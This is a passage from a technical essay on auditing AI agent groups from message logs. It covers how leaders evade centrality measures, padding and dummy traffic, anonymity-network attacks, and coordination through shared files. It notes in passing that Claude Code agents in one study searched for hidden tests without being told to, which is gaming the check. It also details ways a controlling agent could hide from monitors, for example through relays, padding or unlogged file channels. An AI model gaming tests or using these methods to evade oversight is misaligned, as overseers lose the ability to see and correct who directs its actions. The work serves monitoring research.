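These experiments simulated influence using two models. Nobody observed whether any terrorist or Facebook user had less effect on others after their links changed, and it would be impossible to do so for past attacks. The results therefore depend on how well the models describe how influence spreads.

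Independent Cascade and Linear Threshold describe our tree rather badly. The director controls all twelve other agents, but under Independent Cascade it activates an average of only 0.65 agents, because it has a 15 per cent chance of activating each lead and about a 2 per cent chance of activating each worker. Under Linear Threshold, with thresholds of at least one and direction ignored, it activates an average of 3. A lead has four neighbours, so the director can activate it alone only if it draws a threshold of one. A worker always follows its lead, which is its only neighbour.

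Adding a relay widens the discrepancy. The simulated director now activates 10 per cent of the other twelve agents under Independent Cascade, a loss of 85 per cent. Three parallel relays raise the figure to 29 per cent if influence travels only downwards, since each lead has three chances to receive it. A real message queue that delivers everything does not reduce the director's influence. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much influence a leader loses by working through intermediaries in a group of AI agents, at least when the intermediary is plain software. A language model that rewrites each instruction before passing it on may be closer to the simulated relays.

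In 2016 the threshold model also allowed thresholds of zero, so a node that drew zero became active with no active neighbours. The simulation therefore overstated the leader's influence. Later experiments by some of the same researchers set the minimum threshold at one.

Waniek and colleagues also studied networks designed from scratch, in which the leader speaks only to a layer of lieutenants and the lieutenants speak to everyone else. This design is similar to our three relays, but larger. They prove that if each lieutenant has enough members below it, every lieutenant outranks the leader in degree, closeness and betweenness. When they varied the design in a network of 400 nodes, none of the four broad settings they describe both hid the leader well on all three measures and kept its influence high under both models. For example, small groups of lieutenants with many links to the members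 hid the leader well in degree and closeness but not in betweenness, and kept its influence high only under Independent Cascade.

### How hard is it to hide?

An auditor could worry less about hidden leaders if hiding one required more computing power than anyone has. Several papers have examined whether it does, using the idea of an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and a fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

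Waniek and colleagues found that minimising the leader's degree is easy, because it only requires removing the leader's links. Minimising its closeness or betweenness is NP-complete. The proof for closeness relies on the fact that a node in a connected, undirected network has the lowest possible score when it is at the end of a single line through all the others. Deciding whether a given number of deletions can produce that line is as hard as deciding whether a network contains a round trip that visits every node once, a classic NP-complete problem. For betweenness, each permitted new link gives some nodes a shortest path that avoids the leader, and finding the fewest links that serve all of them is the set cover problem, another classic hard problem. Under both models, restoring lost influence with as few new links as possible is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

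A leader may care more about its rank than its score, since a low score doesn't hide it if everyone else's is lower. In *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures*, Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues (2021) therefore required a certain number of nodes to overtake the leader, and allowed changes only among the leader's own contacts. This version of the problem is NP-complete even for degree, because each new link raises the degree of two nodes. In the hardest cases, the number of new links allowed is just large enough if the chosen nodes all link to one another, so one has to find a group in which every such link can be added.

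NP-complete problems can still differ greatly in practice. Dey and Medya (2019), in *Covert Networks*, studied a version in which links can only be added, and only between followers. They compared degree with core centrality, which is the highest k for which a node belongs to a group whose members each have at least k links within the group. Hiding is NP-complete for both measures. For degree, a fast method never needs more than twice the minimum number of new links, and it came close to the minimum in tests on generated networks. For core centrality, no fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the minimum unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

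Core centrality is harder to game than degree in this sense, but it isn't much help with our tree, because every agent in a tree has a core score of 1, with or without a single relay. If there are three parallel relays, the director, relays and leads all score 3, and the workers score 1. The auditor then learns that the director is one of seven nodes, which is better than identifying the wrong node. Dey and Medya also show that an existing covert network design, made with other centralities in mind, hides its leaders from core centrality.

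These results shouldn't reassure an auditor much, because they concern the best possible disguise in the hardest networks, and the experiments show that a simple rule of thumb often works well enough. An engineer who adds a message queue may hide the leader without solving any optimisation problem. Groups of AI agents are also small, so it can be feasible to check every option. In the 11 September network, which has 36 people, Waniek and colleagues count 14,190 ways for the leader to make three local changes and about 1.2 million ways to make five, and they scored all of them.

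### When the analyst expects evasion

The 2016 experiment assumed an analyst who does not consider that the network may have been altered to hide its leader. The 2021 paper drops that assumption and models the problem as a game between an analyst and an evader.

The analyst moves first and chooses among degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality. It may also use each with some probability. The evader knows these probabilities before it rewires its neighbourhood. It can cut its own links and add links between its neighbours, up to a fixed number of changes. The analyst doesn't know how much the evader cares about rank compared with influence, only how likely each attitude is.

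The evader's payoff is a weighted average of two parts. The first depends on its rank and is zero in first place. It rises as the evader moves down the ranking, slowly at first, fastest around 15th place in the main experiments, and then levels off, so dropping from first to second adds very little. The second part depends on the proportional change in the evader's influence. Gains are added in full, but losses are squared before they are subtracted, so losing 10 per cent of its influence subtracts only 0.01 from this part, while losing half subtracts 0.25.

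In equilibrium, the analyst picks the mixture that gives it the best result once the evader has made its best reply. Waniek and colleagues solved two versions of the game.

In one version of the game, whatever the evader gains, including influence, the analyst loses. This version is easier to compute, so the researchers could check every possible rewiring in small networks. Nearly all were dominated, meaning that another rewiring was better for the evader whichever centrality measure the analyst chose. That left 60 of 14,190 rewirings in the 11 September network and 5 of 45,760 in the Madrid network. The paper puts the remaining share at under 1 per cent in general, but its counts give 4 per cent for one type of generated network. The analyst's choice of centrality measure changed the analyst's payoff by less than 1 per cent, while the evader's choice of rewiring could change the evader's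 payoff by more than 100 per cent.

The good rewirings also resembled one another, and the 2016 method was often among them. An auditor who keeps old graphs can therefore look for an agent that loses direct links while its former contacts gain links to each other. Routine reorganisations look the same, so the pattern is only a reason to ask questions.

In the other version, the analyst cares only about finding the evader, and its choice of centrality matters much more. The table shows the average probability that the analyst uses each centrality in equilibrium. Scale-free networks have a few hubs with very many links, small-world networks have local clusters with some long-distance links between them, and random graphs have links placed by chance.

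| Network | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Random graph | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Small-world | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 11 September | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Bali | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Facebook and Google+ (same figures for each) | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Twitter | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

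Waniek and colleagues recommend eigenvector centrality as reliable for many kinds of network, and degree for scale-free ones, where a hub has so many links that cutting a few makes no difference. In random graphs, closeness did better once the evader could make about 15 or more changes. The Bali network is an exception, with only 17 members in two parts joined by a single person, the leader.

This advice has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. To keep the second version of the game manageable, Waniek and colleagues allowed the evader only variants of the 2016 method. That method was designed against degree, closeness and betweenness, and in 2016 its inventors described hiding from eigenvector centrality as an unsolved problem. Eigenvector centrality may have succeeded partly because the evader's methods weren't designed to counter it. It also did well, though, in the first version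 of the game, where the analyst could use it and the evader could choose any local rewiring.

For groups of AI agents, the more serious limit is that the evader in the game can't add a node. In the one-relay network, eigenvector centrality ranks the director fifth, no better than closeness does. The evader could have moved one lead behind another, and that change pushed the director further down in eigenvector centrality than in any other measure. A tree of thirteen agents is not much like the networks in the table.

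An auditor also doesn't have to pick one centrality, since computing all four takes no longer than reading the log. Disagreement can be informative. In the original tree, for example, the leads rank first on degree and the director ranks first on closeness. But the four measures can also all rank the wrong agent first. With one relay, the relay comes first on all four, tied with the leads on degree.

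A later journal version, *Hiding from Centrality Measures*, adds an analysis of what the evader can achieve by adding or removing a single link. *Hiding in Multilayer Networks* extends the problem to people with several kinds of tie.

### Groups that hide together

Control may rest with several agents, none of which stands out alone. Group centralities score a set of nodes as a unit. Group degree, for example, is the share of nodes outside the set that have a link to at least one member. In the network with three parallel relays, the three leads have a group degree of 12/13, because together they have links to every other agent except the director. The director and the relays together have a group degree of 3/12.

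In *Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures*, Waniek and Rahwan (2023) tested how easily a group can lower its centrality scores by removing links. They used group versions of degree, closeness and betweenness, as well as GED-walk, which counts the walks through the network that touch the group. In most of the experiments, a group of 50 nodes in a generated network of 5,000 could remove 50 links. The groups were either one dense cluster, several separate cells or members scattered at random.

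The three types of group were equally hard to hide, and results were similar in scale-free, small-world and random networks. Waniek and Rahwan conclude that the analyst's choice of measure matters more than the structure of the network or the positions of the group's members. Removing links inside the group was less effective than removing links at random. The best general method was to minimise group degree, which a computer can do quickly. In networks small enough to try every option, this method usually achieved 50 to 100 per cent of the best possible reduction in the other three scores.

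This seems to conflict with the 2021 game, in which the best centrality depended heavily on the type of network, but the two studies address different questions. The game is about which measure gives the analyst the best chance of ranking one evader near the top, while the later paper is about how far a group's score falls and doesn't include eigenvector centrality. An auditor can accept both results by choosing the measure carefully and not assuming that an unusual network structure will protect it.

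Hiding was easier in small, sparse networks. This is a problem for anyone monitoring AI agents arranged in a tree, because a tree connects a group with the fewest possible links. Larger groups also hid more easily, but they were allowed to remove more links, so this result is hard to interpret.

Unlike the earlier experiments, this one doesn't measure influence. A group that really cuts 50 links to the rest of the network may lose control, in which case a lower score is correct. Waniek and Rahwan have in mind links that a group can conceal, such as calls on satellite phones or secret meetings between banks. Those links still exist but are missing from the record, so the finding is more about unlogged channels than relays.

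### Taking relays out of the graph

Waniek and colleagues concluded in 2016 that security work needs specialised tools that use information about what the nodes and links are, as well as how they connect. For example, if the monitor knows that a node only forwards messages, it can delete the node and join each sender directly to the receiver. This turns our one-relay network back into the original tree, and does the same for the three-relay network once the monitor merges duplicate edges.

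To do this, the monitor must match individual messages. Suppose all twelve instructions in the tree pass through one queue, with four agents sending to it and twelve receiving from it. If the monitor deletes the queue and joins every sender to every receiver other than itself, it draws 45 edges instead of 12, many of them between agents that never exchanged a message. If each message carries an identifier, the monitor can draw the correct 12 edges.

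The auditor must also know that the relay decides nothing. For a message queue, comparing its input text with its output text is enough. That comparison is not enough for a language model, which may rephrase every instruction without changing its meaning, or leave the wording almost intact and remove the word "not". An agent that forwards nine messages in ten unchanged and holds back the tenth looks like a relay most of the time, but it has effective control whenever it chooses to use it. When in doubt, the auditor should compute the ranking with and without the suspected relay and report both.

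### Agents with several supervisors

Parallel relays cause another problem because they give each lead three immediate superiors. Many measures of hierarchy assume that everyone should have only one immediate superior. *On the Origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks* (2013) makes this a condition of a perfect hierarchy, along with having no cycles and having a pyramid shape, in which each commander has more than one subordinate.

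Krackhardt had the same ideal, and two of his four measures fall when a network departs from it. One is efficiency. Zafeiris and Vicsek explain that it falls when there is more than one path between a superior and a subordinate, because only one is necessary to keep the group connected. The three-relay network has 21 links, although 15 would be enough. The other measure is the share of pairs that have a least upper bound, meaning a common superior who ranks below all their other common superiors. In the original tree every pair has one. With three relays, two agents from different teams have all three relays as superiors, and no relay is below another, so 48 of the 120 pairs have no least upper bound and the measure falls from 1 to 0.6. By both measures the hierarchy would therefore appear weaker, although one director still controls everybody.

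Whether a relay ought to make a group more or less hierarchical depends on what the word means, and one way to settle this is to state the principles first. Carbonell-Nicolau (2025), in *Measuring hierarchy*, does this for groups in which nobody has more than one immediate supervisor. He proposes three:

- Anonymity: renaming the individuals doesn't change how hierarchical a group is.
- Subordination Removal: a group becomes less hierarchical when someone moves up a level, together with everyone below them, to report to their supervisor's supervisor. If there is nobody higher, they report to no one.
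- The Replication Principle: two identical copies of a group, taken together, are as hierarchical as one.

For groups of equal size, he proves that the first two principles rank one group as strictly more hierarchical than another exactly when a series of such moves, along with some renaming, turns the more hierarchical group into the other. The principles don't rank the many pairs of groups that can't be compared this way. A measure may rank those pairs in any way, but it must agree with the principles on all the others.

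The average number of supervisors per agent, direct and indirect, rises when we add the relay, while global reaching centrality falls. In the thirteen-agent tree, the director has no supervisors, each lead has one and each worker has two, so the average is 21/13, or 1.62. With one relay, it is 34/14, or 2.43.

A comparison between groups of equal size shows that global reaching centrality violates Subordination Removal. In the fourteen-node network with one relay, the three leads can be moved back to report to the director, which leaves the relay under the director with no subordinates. By Subordination Removal, each of the three moves makes the group less hierarchical, but global reaching centrality rises from 0.88 to 0.95. An auditor who relied on this measure would conclude that a longer chain of command is flatter. Neither number measures control, which is the same in both groups.

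Carbonell-Nicolau notes that his 2025 definition can't represent someone with several immediate supervisors. In *Measuring Hierarchy With Multiple Supervisors* he extends the theory to any directed graph without cycles. He finds that flattening becomes path-dependent, so telling whether one group is flatter than another generally requires tracing the order in which the subordinate relations disappeared.

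The same two removals can produce different groups depending on their order. In the one-relay network, for example, suppose the relay also sends instructions straight to one worker, who then has two immediate supervisors, the relay and the worker's lead. Under the 2025 rule, unchanged, a worker who leaves a supervisor moves to that supervisor's own supervisor. If the worker leaves its lead first, it moves to the relay, which already supervises it. If it then leaves the relay, it reports to the director alone. In the opposite order, the worker leaves the relay and moves to the director, then leaves its lead and moves to the relay again, so it ends with two supervisors, the relay and the director.

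The trouble arises because two routes lead from the relay to the worker. Carbonell-Nicolau shows that it disappears in what he calls multipath-free hierarchies, in which at most one directed path connects any individual to any other. In these hierarchies, a single condition on the two finished graphs is enough to compare them. The thirteen-agent tree is multipath-free with or without one relay, but the network with three parallel relays is not, because the director has three paths to every lead and every worker. Adding spare relays for reliability therefore also makes it harder to tell whether the next change flattens the group.

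The extended theory leaves an auditor to choose between two versions of Subordination Removal, which treat redundant lines differently. The relay's direct line to the worker is redundant because the relay could already reach that worker through the lead. One version lets such lines add to the measured hierarchy, and the stronger version treats them as not changing the chain of command. The auditor has to choose because existing measures don't all ignore redundant lines. For example, *Measuring leadership and productivity in an organisational structure* (2025) studies a leadership score that averages over all the ways to leave each person with one superior. The three-relay network has 27 such ways. Removing a redundant line can change this score even though everyone keeps the same set of superiors, counting indirect ones.

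Several supervisors may also mean that control is divided. Companies with a matrix structure, in which employees report to more than one boss, regularly have this problem. OpenStax's *Authority establishing organizational relationships*, part of a management textbook, describes how Unilever once had one chief executive for North America and another for Europe, and employees in divisions that worked in both places were unsure whose decisions took precedence. Three relays that copy one director can produce the same graph as three managers who decide independently, with three edges into every lead. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out what a lead does when the three messages conflict.

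## Padding: dummy traffic in anonymity networks and message-weighted scores

An auditor may count the messages on each edge to learn more than the edges alone show, because three relays that copy one director can leave the same edges as three independent managers. An edge with a thousand instructions probably matters more than an edge with two. But a faulty retry loop or a group of workers that send many messages can pad the counts.

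### Counting messages

Weighted degree is the number of messages an agent sends or receives, as opposed to the number of agents it has links with. Dividing the messages an agent sends by the group's total gives its share of messages sent. A concentration index turns all the shares into one number. The best known is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market:

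Concentration = sum of (share of messages sent)² over all agents

It equals 1 if one agent sends everything and 1/N if all N agents send equally.

Suppose each of the twelve order edges in the thirteen-agent tree carries ten messages. The director sends 30 of the 120, or 25 per cent. Each lead also sends 30, so we can't distinguish the director from a lead by share even before anyone adds padding. If the workers then exchange 900 messages about the layout of a spreadsheet, the director's share drops to 30 of 1,020, or 2.9 per cent, although it sends the same 30 orders and everyone still follows them.

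| Traffic | Director's share | Busiest worker's share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 orders | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Plus 270 messages, 30 from each worker | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.077 |
| Plus 900 messages, 100 from each worker | 2.9% | 9.8% | 0.090 |
| Plus 900 messages, all from one worker | 2.9% | 88% | 0.78 |

Padding can move the concentration index either way, even though the director has the same control in all four rows. In the second row, all thirteen agents send 30 messages each, and the index is at its minimum of 1/13. In the last row, the index looks like that of a very steep hierarchy with a worker at the top.

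These scores also fail the second half of the test, because they don't change if the leads still receive the director's orders but stop following them. Trophic incoherence has a related problem, since heavy report traffic can put the director on the bottom level. A count of entries on a shared message board is just as easy to inflate.

### Communication intensity among language-model agents

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a more careful version of message weighting. In its experiments with 100 agents, networks of language-model agents grew step by step from four unconnected agents. At each step, a program chose possible senders and receivers, favouring types of agent that already had a lot of traffic. The sender wrote a message, and the receiver decided how strong a connection to grant by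 setting three numbers: a budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), a number of extra rounds of conversation, and a level of reasoning effort. The program then rescaled the numbers so that every step added the same total.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's importance in two ways. One is its share of all communication intensity, separately for incoming and outgoing traffic. The other is a ratio:

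Communication influence = outgoing intensity / incoming intensity

Larger models usually had more influence than smaller ones from the same family, but prompts could reverse this. Explainer agents generally had more influence than verifier agents, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model.

In a further experiment, the researchers froze the finished networks and ran five rounds of conversation on them. False claims that started with central agents reached more of the network than claims that started with peripheral agents. This supports a link between intensity and influence, but the setup partly guarantees that result, because the weights determined how much each connection could carry. A message count in an ordinary log doesn't affect the conversation it describes.

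The design offers some protection against padding. The receiver sets the weight and each step's total is fixed, so a sender gains nothing merely by repeating itself. However, the senders were instructed to persuade the receiver to connect, so a high weight may partly reflect persuasive writing.

When calculated without the receiver's judgement, the influence ratio resists some kinds of padding but not others. In our tree with ten messages per order edge, each lead sends 30 messages and receives 10, for a ratio of 3. The director receives nothing, so its ratio has no finite value, which distinguishes it from the other agents. If each worker also sends 100 messages to other workers and receives 100 from them, its ratio is 100/110, or 0.91, which is still below the leads' ratio. But if one worker sends all 900 of these extra messages and receives no replies, its ratio is 90. If every recipient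 acknowledges every order, all thirteen agents have a ratio of 1.

### What dummy traffic hides

Designers of anonymity networks have studied padding for much longer and use it deliberately. A mix network passes messages through servers that hold them for a while, change their encrypted form and send them on in a different order, so someone watching both sides of a server can't easily match incoming and outgoing messages. Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe (2020), in *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication*, call the set of users who might have sent a given message its anonymity set.

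Dummy messages enlarge this set. They carry nothing useful, and a server or the receiver later discards them, but an eavesdropper can't tell them from real messages. If Alice sends a dummy while Bob sends a real message, then to the eavesdropper either could have sent the real one.

How many dummies a network needs depends on what it has to hide. A modest goal is to hide which user sent which message, and a stronger one is to also hide how many messages each user sends. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the stronger goal requires every user to send at least as many messages as the total number of real messages the network delivers. Otherwise an observer can count a user's messages and conclude that the user didn't send all the real ones. If the thirteen agents wanted this protection for their 120 orders, each would have to send 120 messages, for a total of 1,560, including 1,440 dummies.

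### The anonymity trilemma

*Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) restates and extends an earlier proof by Das and others that no anonymity network can combine strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth overhead. Strong anonymity means that an observer who has to decide which of two users sent a message does only negligibly better than by guessing at random.

The reasoning starts from a simple attack on a network that delivers every message within ℓ rounds, where each user sends a real or dummy message with probability p per round. When a message arrives, the attacker checks whether either of two suspects was silent for the last ℓ rounds. If so, the other sent it. The chance that an innocent suspect was silent throughout those rounds is (1 − p)^ℓ.

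With p = 0.1 and ℓ = 10, that chance is 35 per cent. Users can reduce it to about 0.1 per cent by sending four dummies for every real message, which raises p to 0.5 but uses more bandwidth. The network can get the same reduction by letting messages take up to 66 rounds, but delivery then takes longer.

Das and colleagues show that strong anonymity is impossible whenever ℓ × p is below 1, even if the attacker controls no servers. Meeting that threshold doesn't guarantee strong anonymity, since the product in our example was already exactly 1. If the attacker controls some servers, strong anonymity also requires a delay that grows with the level of security, unless the network uses an extreme amount of bandwidth.

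The exception for extreme bandwidth covers networks in which all the users cooperate to hide each sender. For every real message, every other user also sends a packet, and the receiver needs all of them to read it. Strong anonymity is then possible whatever the delay, but the traffic is enormous. Tor, which millions of people use, keeps delay and bandwidth low but doesn't provide strong anonymity against someone who can watch the whole network. *Echomix* (2025), a proposal for an anonymous messaging system, considers it impossible to extend Tor to protect against such an observer, because Tor has to carry applications that need quick replies.

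Dummy messages are not always necessary. *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (2026) reports strong guarantees without them for networks with many mix servers working side by side. This is consistent with the trilemma, because real messages from other users also provide cover if enough of them pass through the network at the same time.

### Recovering regular contacts

Padding that protects a single message may not hide whom a user regularly writes to. In 2003 Danezis published the statistical disclosure attack, which finds these regular recipients by averaging over many rounds. Suppose a mix server sends messages in batches of ten, and each message can go to any of 100 recipients. Alice sends one message in some of the batches, and half of her messages go to Bob. Everyone else's messages are spread evenly over all 100 recipients.

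In a batch without Alice, Bob receives an average of 0.10 messages. In a batch with her, he receives 0.5 from Alice and 9 × 0.01 from the others, or 0.59. The attacker sees only the totals, but can subtract the background:

Alice's share to Bob = Bob's average when she sends − (batch size − 1) × Bob's usual share of traffic

This gives 0.59 − 0.09 = 0.50, without tracing any message through the server.

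If Alice makes half of her messages dummies, the estimate for Bob drops to 0.25, but he still stands out from people she never writes to. Alice's estimated shares no longer add up to 1, because some of her messages reach nobody. Mathewson and Dingledine, in *Practical Traffic Analysis*, call this change in the attack "trivial". Padding slows the attack, sometimes so much that it becomes impractical. The attack can fail completely if Alice sends the same number of messages in every round forever, because the attacker then never sees the network without her. It also fails if she keeps changing her contacts.

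Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2019), in *Meet the Family of Statistical Disclosure Attacks*, compared several versions of the attack and found that the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of rounds and roughly twice as high for a user who sends half as often. For 100 equally active users with ten regular contacts each and batches of ten, their formula for the most accurate version implies that after 20,000 rounds the estimated share of a user's messages that goes to a given contact is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. The true share is 10 per cent, so the contacts are easy to pick out.

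A trained model can need far fewer messages when choosing between only two suspects. In *LLMix*, Mavroudis and Elahi (2025) trained a language model from scratch on simulated traffic records instead of text. In a network of 100 users, it picked the true sender of the two with 58 per cent accuracy after about one message and 96 per cent after about 21. Entropy, a standard measure of an observer's uncertainty, barely changed. By this measure, a message was hidden among about 58 others at the start and 57 at the end. Entropy is calculated for each message separately and then averaged, so it largely misses what an attacker learns by combining messages.

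### What carries over to a log

Dummy traffic in an anonymity network hides who communicates with whom. A log monitor already has that information, because each entry names a sender and a receiver. If workers exchange 900 extra messages, the log still contains the director's 30 orders and the names of the leads who received them, so the padding hides only which of the 1,020 messages matter.

The trilemma therefore gives an auditor little reassurance. Hiding a sender requires long delays or a lot of dummy traffic, but lowering a sender's share of the traffic is easy. The 900 messages don't delay any orders, and the director and the leads don't have to send any dummies. The padding only requires extra use of the models, and a group may produce it by accident.

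The subtraction behind statistical disclosure is more useful, because it lets an auditor compare what an agent does after a message from the director with what it does otherwise. If a lead starts a new task in 60 per cent of the hours when the director writes and in 10 per cent of other hours, the director's messages probably matter, however many messages the workers exchange. Mavroudis and Elahi's results suggest that auditors should accumulate such evidence over many messages rather than judge each message alone.

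Like the attack, the comparison doesn't work on a director that writes every hour, because there are no quiet hours to compare with. An auditor also faces a problem that Danezis didn't, because the auditor wants to know what the messages caused, not just where they went. If a client's email prompts both the director's message and the lead's new task, the two will coincide even if the lead never reads the message.

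### Capping the weights

The most obvious repair is to limit how much any edge can count. If the 900 messages run around a ring, with each of the nine workers sending 100 to the next, a cap of ten messages per edge reduces them to 90 and raises the director's share to 30 of 210, or 14 per cent. But if every worker writes to all eight others, the messages are spread over 72 edges, an average of 12.5 each. Capping every edge at ten then reduces them only to 720, and the director's share is 30 of 840, or 3.6 per cent, hardly better than without the cap.

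A cap of one produces the same shares and reduces the weights to an adjacency matrix like the one in *MOC*. The score then depends only on which agents messaged which, so the problems with relays and return messages come back. In our example, messages between all the workers lower global reaching centrality from 0.94 to 0.31, whether they send 72 messages or 900. The cap also removes the difference between a lead who received ten orders and one who received a single misdirected email.

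A milder approach gives each receiver one unit of weight to divide among its senders in proportion to their messages. In the tree with 100 extra messages to and from each worker, the leads still receive messages only from the director, so the director gets three of the twelve units, or 25 per cent. But if the workers send those messages to their own leads as status reports, each lead receives 310 messages, of which ten are from the director. The director's share then falls to 0.8 per cent, lower than the 2.9 per cent it would be without this approach.

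Limits can also apply to the agents themselves. *TrustMix* (Shen, Walter and Roos, 2026) describes an anonymity network for mobile devices that can detect when someone sends more messages than allowed without revealing who it is. A company that runs its own agents can set a quota without the cryptography. However, the quota has to leave room for real work. If every agent may send the 30 messages that the director and the leads need, the workers can still send 30 each, and concentration is lowest when they do.

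### Discarding duplicates

Removing repeated messages works well against retries. If each message has an identifier and a retry keeps the original one, the monitor can count the message once, however often the software sends it. Removing repeats doesn't affect conversation between workers, because those messages differ from one another.

Without identifiers, the monitor has to find duplicates by comparing text, which can remove repeated messages that are separate decisions. Suppose the director approves ten stages of work by sending each lead the word "approved" ten times, while the leads write 90 different instructions. After the monitor removes duplicates, the director has three messages out of 93, or 3.2 per cent, so removing duplicates lowers the director's share almost as much as the 900 extra messages did. Removing near-duplicates as well makes this worse, because orders often follow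 a template. A language model can also word the same empty message differently every time, so padding may pass the filter more easily than orders do.

### Weighting messages by their effect

The fix that comes closest to measuring control is to count a message only if it changes what the receiver does. In the ideal case, the 900 messages weigh nothing, the 120 orders keep their weight, and the director's share returns to 25 per cent. If the leads ignore the director, its share falls to zero, as it should.

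*Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) goes partway toward this by using edge weights that a group of agents learns during training. It adds up the weights on edges into the agent that makes the final decision, with separate totals for agents that supply useful answers and for those whose contributions are redundant or misleading. If training has worked, the second total is low, no matter how much those agents write. For an auditor, the drawback is that the totals include only direct edges into the final agent. If a worker produces the final output in our tree, the director has no such edge and scores zero. The weights also have to come from training on a task with a known measure of success, which an ordinary log doesn't provide.

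Observing a message's effect more directly requires an intervention test. Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar attack on anonymity networks, in which the attacker blocks a suspect's messages and checks whether an expected message still arrives. Dummy messages don't help much against this attack, so the network has to send extra copies of real messages by other routes.

Extra copies also mislead an auditor who tests messages by withholding them one at a time. If the director sends the same order through two relays, withholding either copy changes nothing, so both get a weight of zero. An order to carry on as planned also gets a weight of zero, even if the receiver would have obeyed an order to stop.

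Padding can still lower the director's share if the test makes mistakes. Suppose the test correctly identifies all 120 orders but wrongly finds an effect in 5 per cent of other messages. The 900 extra messages then count as 45, and the director's share is 30 of 165, or 18 per cent. With 9,000 extra messages, the share falls to 5 per cent. The test means a group needs twenty times as much padding for the same effect, but a group that generates enough, deliberately or not, can still make the director's share very small.

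## Shared files: coordination that a message log misses in coding teams

An agent can use a shared file to change what everybody does without sending a message. This is the reverse of padding, which adds messages that change nothing. Suppose the lead of a four-agent coding team writes a plan to a file, and the three workers open it and start on their parts. A monitor that logs only messages shows four unconnected nodes. No node can reach another, so global reaching centrality is 0. If the monitor adds the file as a node, with an edge from the lead to the file and an edge from the file to each worker, the score is 0.81. If it instead draws edges directly from the lead to each worker, the score is 1.

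Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, a term from research on how termites build nests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its usual forms among language-model agents: shared documents, code repositories, notes on shared work and task queues. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a system in which a manager agent assigns tasks through a shared issue board.

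### The coding-team study

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, measured how much coordination goes through messages and how much through files. They recorded 1,902 runs in which Claude Code agents, all using the same model, wrote small Python programs. They represented each run as a network with agents and files as nodes. A message is an edge from one agent to another, a write is an edge from an agent to a file, and a read is an edge from a file to an agent. Every edge has a time, a size in bytes and a token count.

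There were two main tasks. In the distributed task, the researchers cut the specification of one function into four parts and dealt them out, so the team had to piece the whole together. In the chained task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree with its neighbours on what to pass along. The researchers varied three things:

- Team size was one, two, four or eight agents, with up to sixteen in an extra series on longer chains.
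- Team structure was either flat or had a coordinator, an agent whose own prompt gave it that title. The other agents' prompts didn't mention it.
- File policy made shared files forbidden (apart from the program itself), allowed or mandatory.

The table gives the average number of edges per run for flat teams on the distributed task, with files allowed. All 30 of these runs passed the tests.

| Agents | Messages | File writes | File reads |
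|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

With eight agents, only about 15 of the reads were of the team's own files. Most of the others were of material outside the team's folder, such as the hidden tests, which the agents looked for although no prompt told them to.

Much of the growth in messages came from introductions. Most pairs made contact early and then had little more to discuss, so the average fell from about three messages per ordered pair in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight. These greetings can distort reachability scores. In their analysis of network shape, Destefanis and Aste linked two agents only if at least one had messaged the other twice. Under this rule, the average agent in a team of eight had 5.5 partners on the distributed task and 3.0 on the chained task.

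### What a message graph of these runs would miss

When files were mandatory, teams of eight on the distributed task used about 1,700 tokens per run on messages, compared with 10,500 when files were optional. In a quarter of the mandatory-file runs on that task, the agents sent no messages. A graph built only from messages would show these agents as isolated nodes, even though they were working on one program together.

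A company could set this rule just to save money and empty the message log as a side effect. On the distributed task, the rule cut the output tokens of eight-agent teams by about 42 per cent. On the chained task, where agents already passed their work through files, it added about 10 per cent.

Large teams on the longest chain needed no rule. With sixteen agents and files allowed, only 8 of 20 runs included any messages addressed to a particular agent. In the other 12, agents used files and broadcasts to the whole team. All 20 runs passed. A monitor that ignores broadcasts would record no edges in those 12 runs. If every agent broadcast at least once, a monitor that draws an edge from each sender to the other fifteen agents would record a complete graph. Global reaching centrality is 0 for both graphs.

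Destefanis and Aste also found that naming a coordinator did not produce a hub or reliably improve success, which fits Anthropic's experience with appointed chief executives. But Destefanis and Aste looked for hubs only in the messages, by searching for channels that carried more than an even share of an agent's traffic. This method can't detect a coordinator that leads by writing the plan file, and it might also miss one that writes equally often to all seven colleagues. The evidence on success rates is stronger. In a repeat of 244 runs, where the agents couldn't access the hidden tests, flat and coordinated teams did about equally well, although that doesn't show whose plan they followed.

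The record also has an unlogged channel, because it includes the files that agents opened with their file tools but not those they opened through the shell, the computer's command line. As a result, ten runs have no record of anyone writing the finished program, and an unknown number of reads are missing too.

An auditor should also be careful with a score from a single run. The researchers collected data on the flat teams twice with identical prompts, and one configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run the first time and 2.0 the second. The numbers come from one model and a few small artificial tasks, so they are a poor guide to how much a message log would miss elsewhere.

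### When everything goes through one board

Adding files as nodes solves the problem with the lead's plan file only while the lead is its sole writer. If the workers add progress notes to the same file and the lead reads them, every edge is part of a cycle and global reaching centrality returns to 0.

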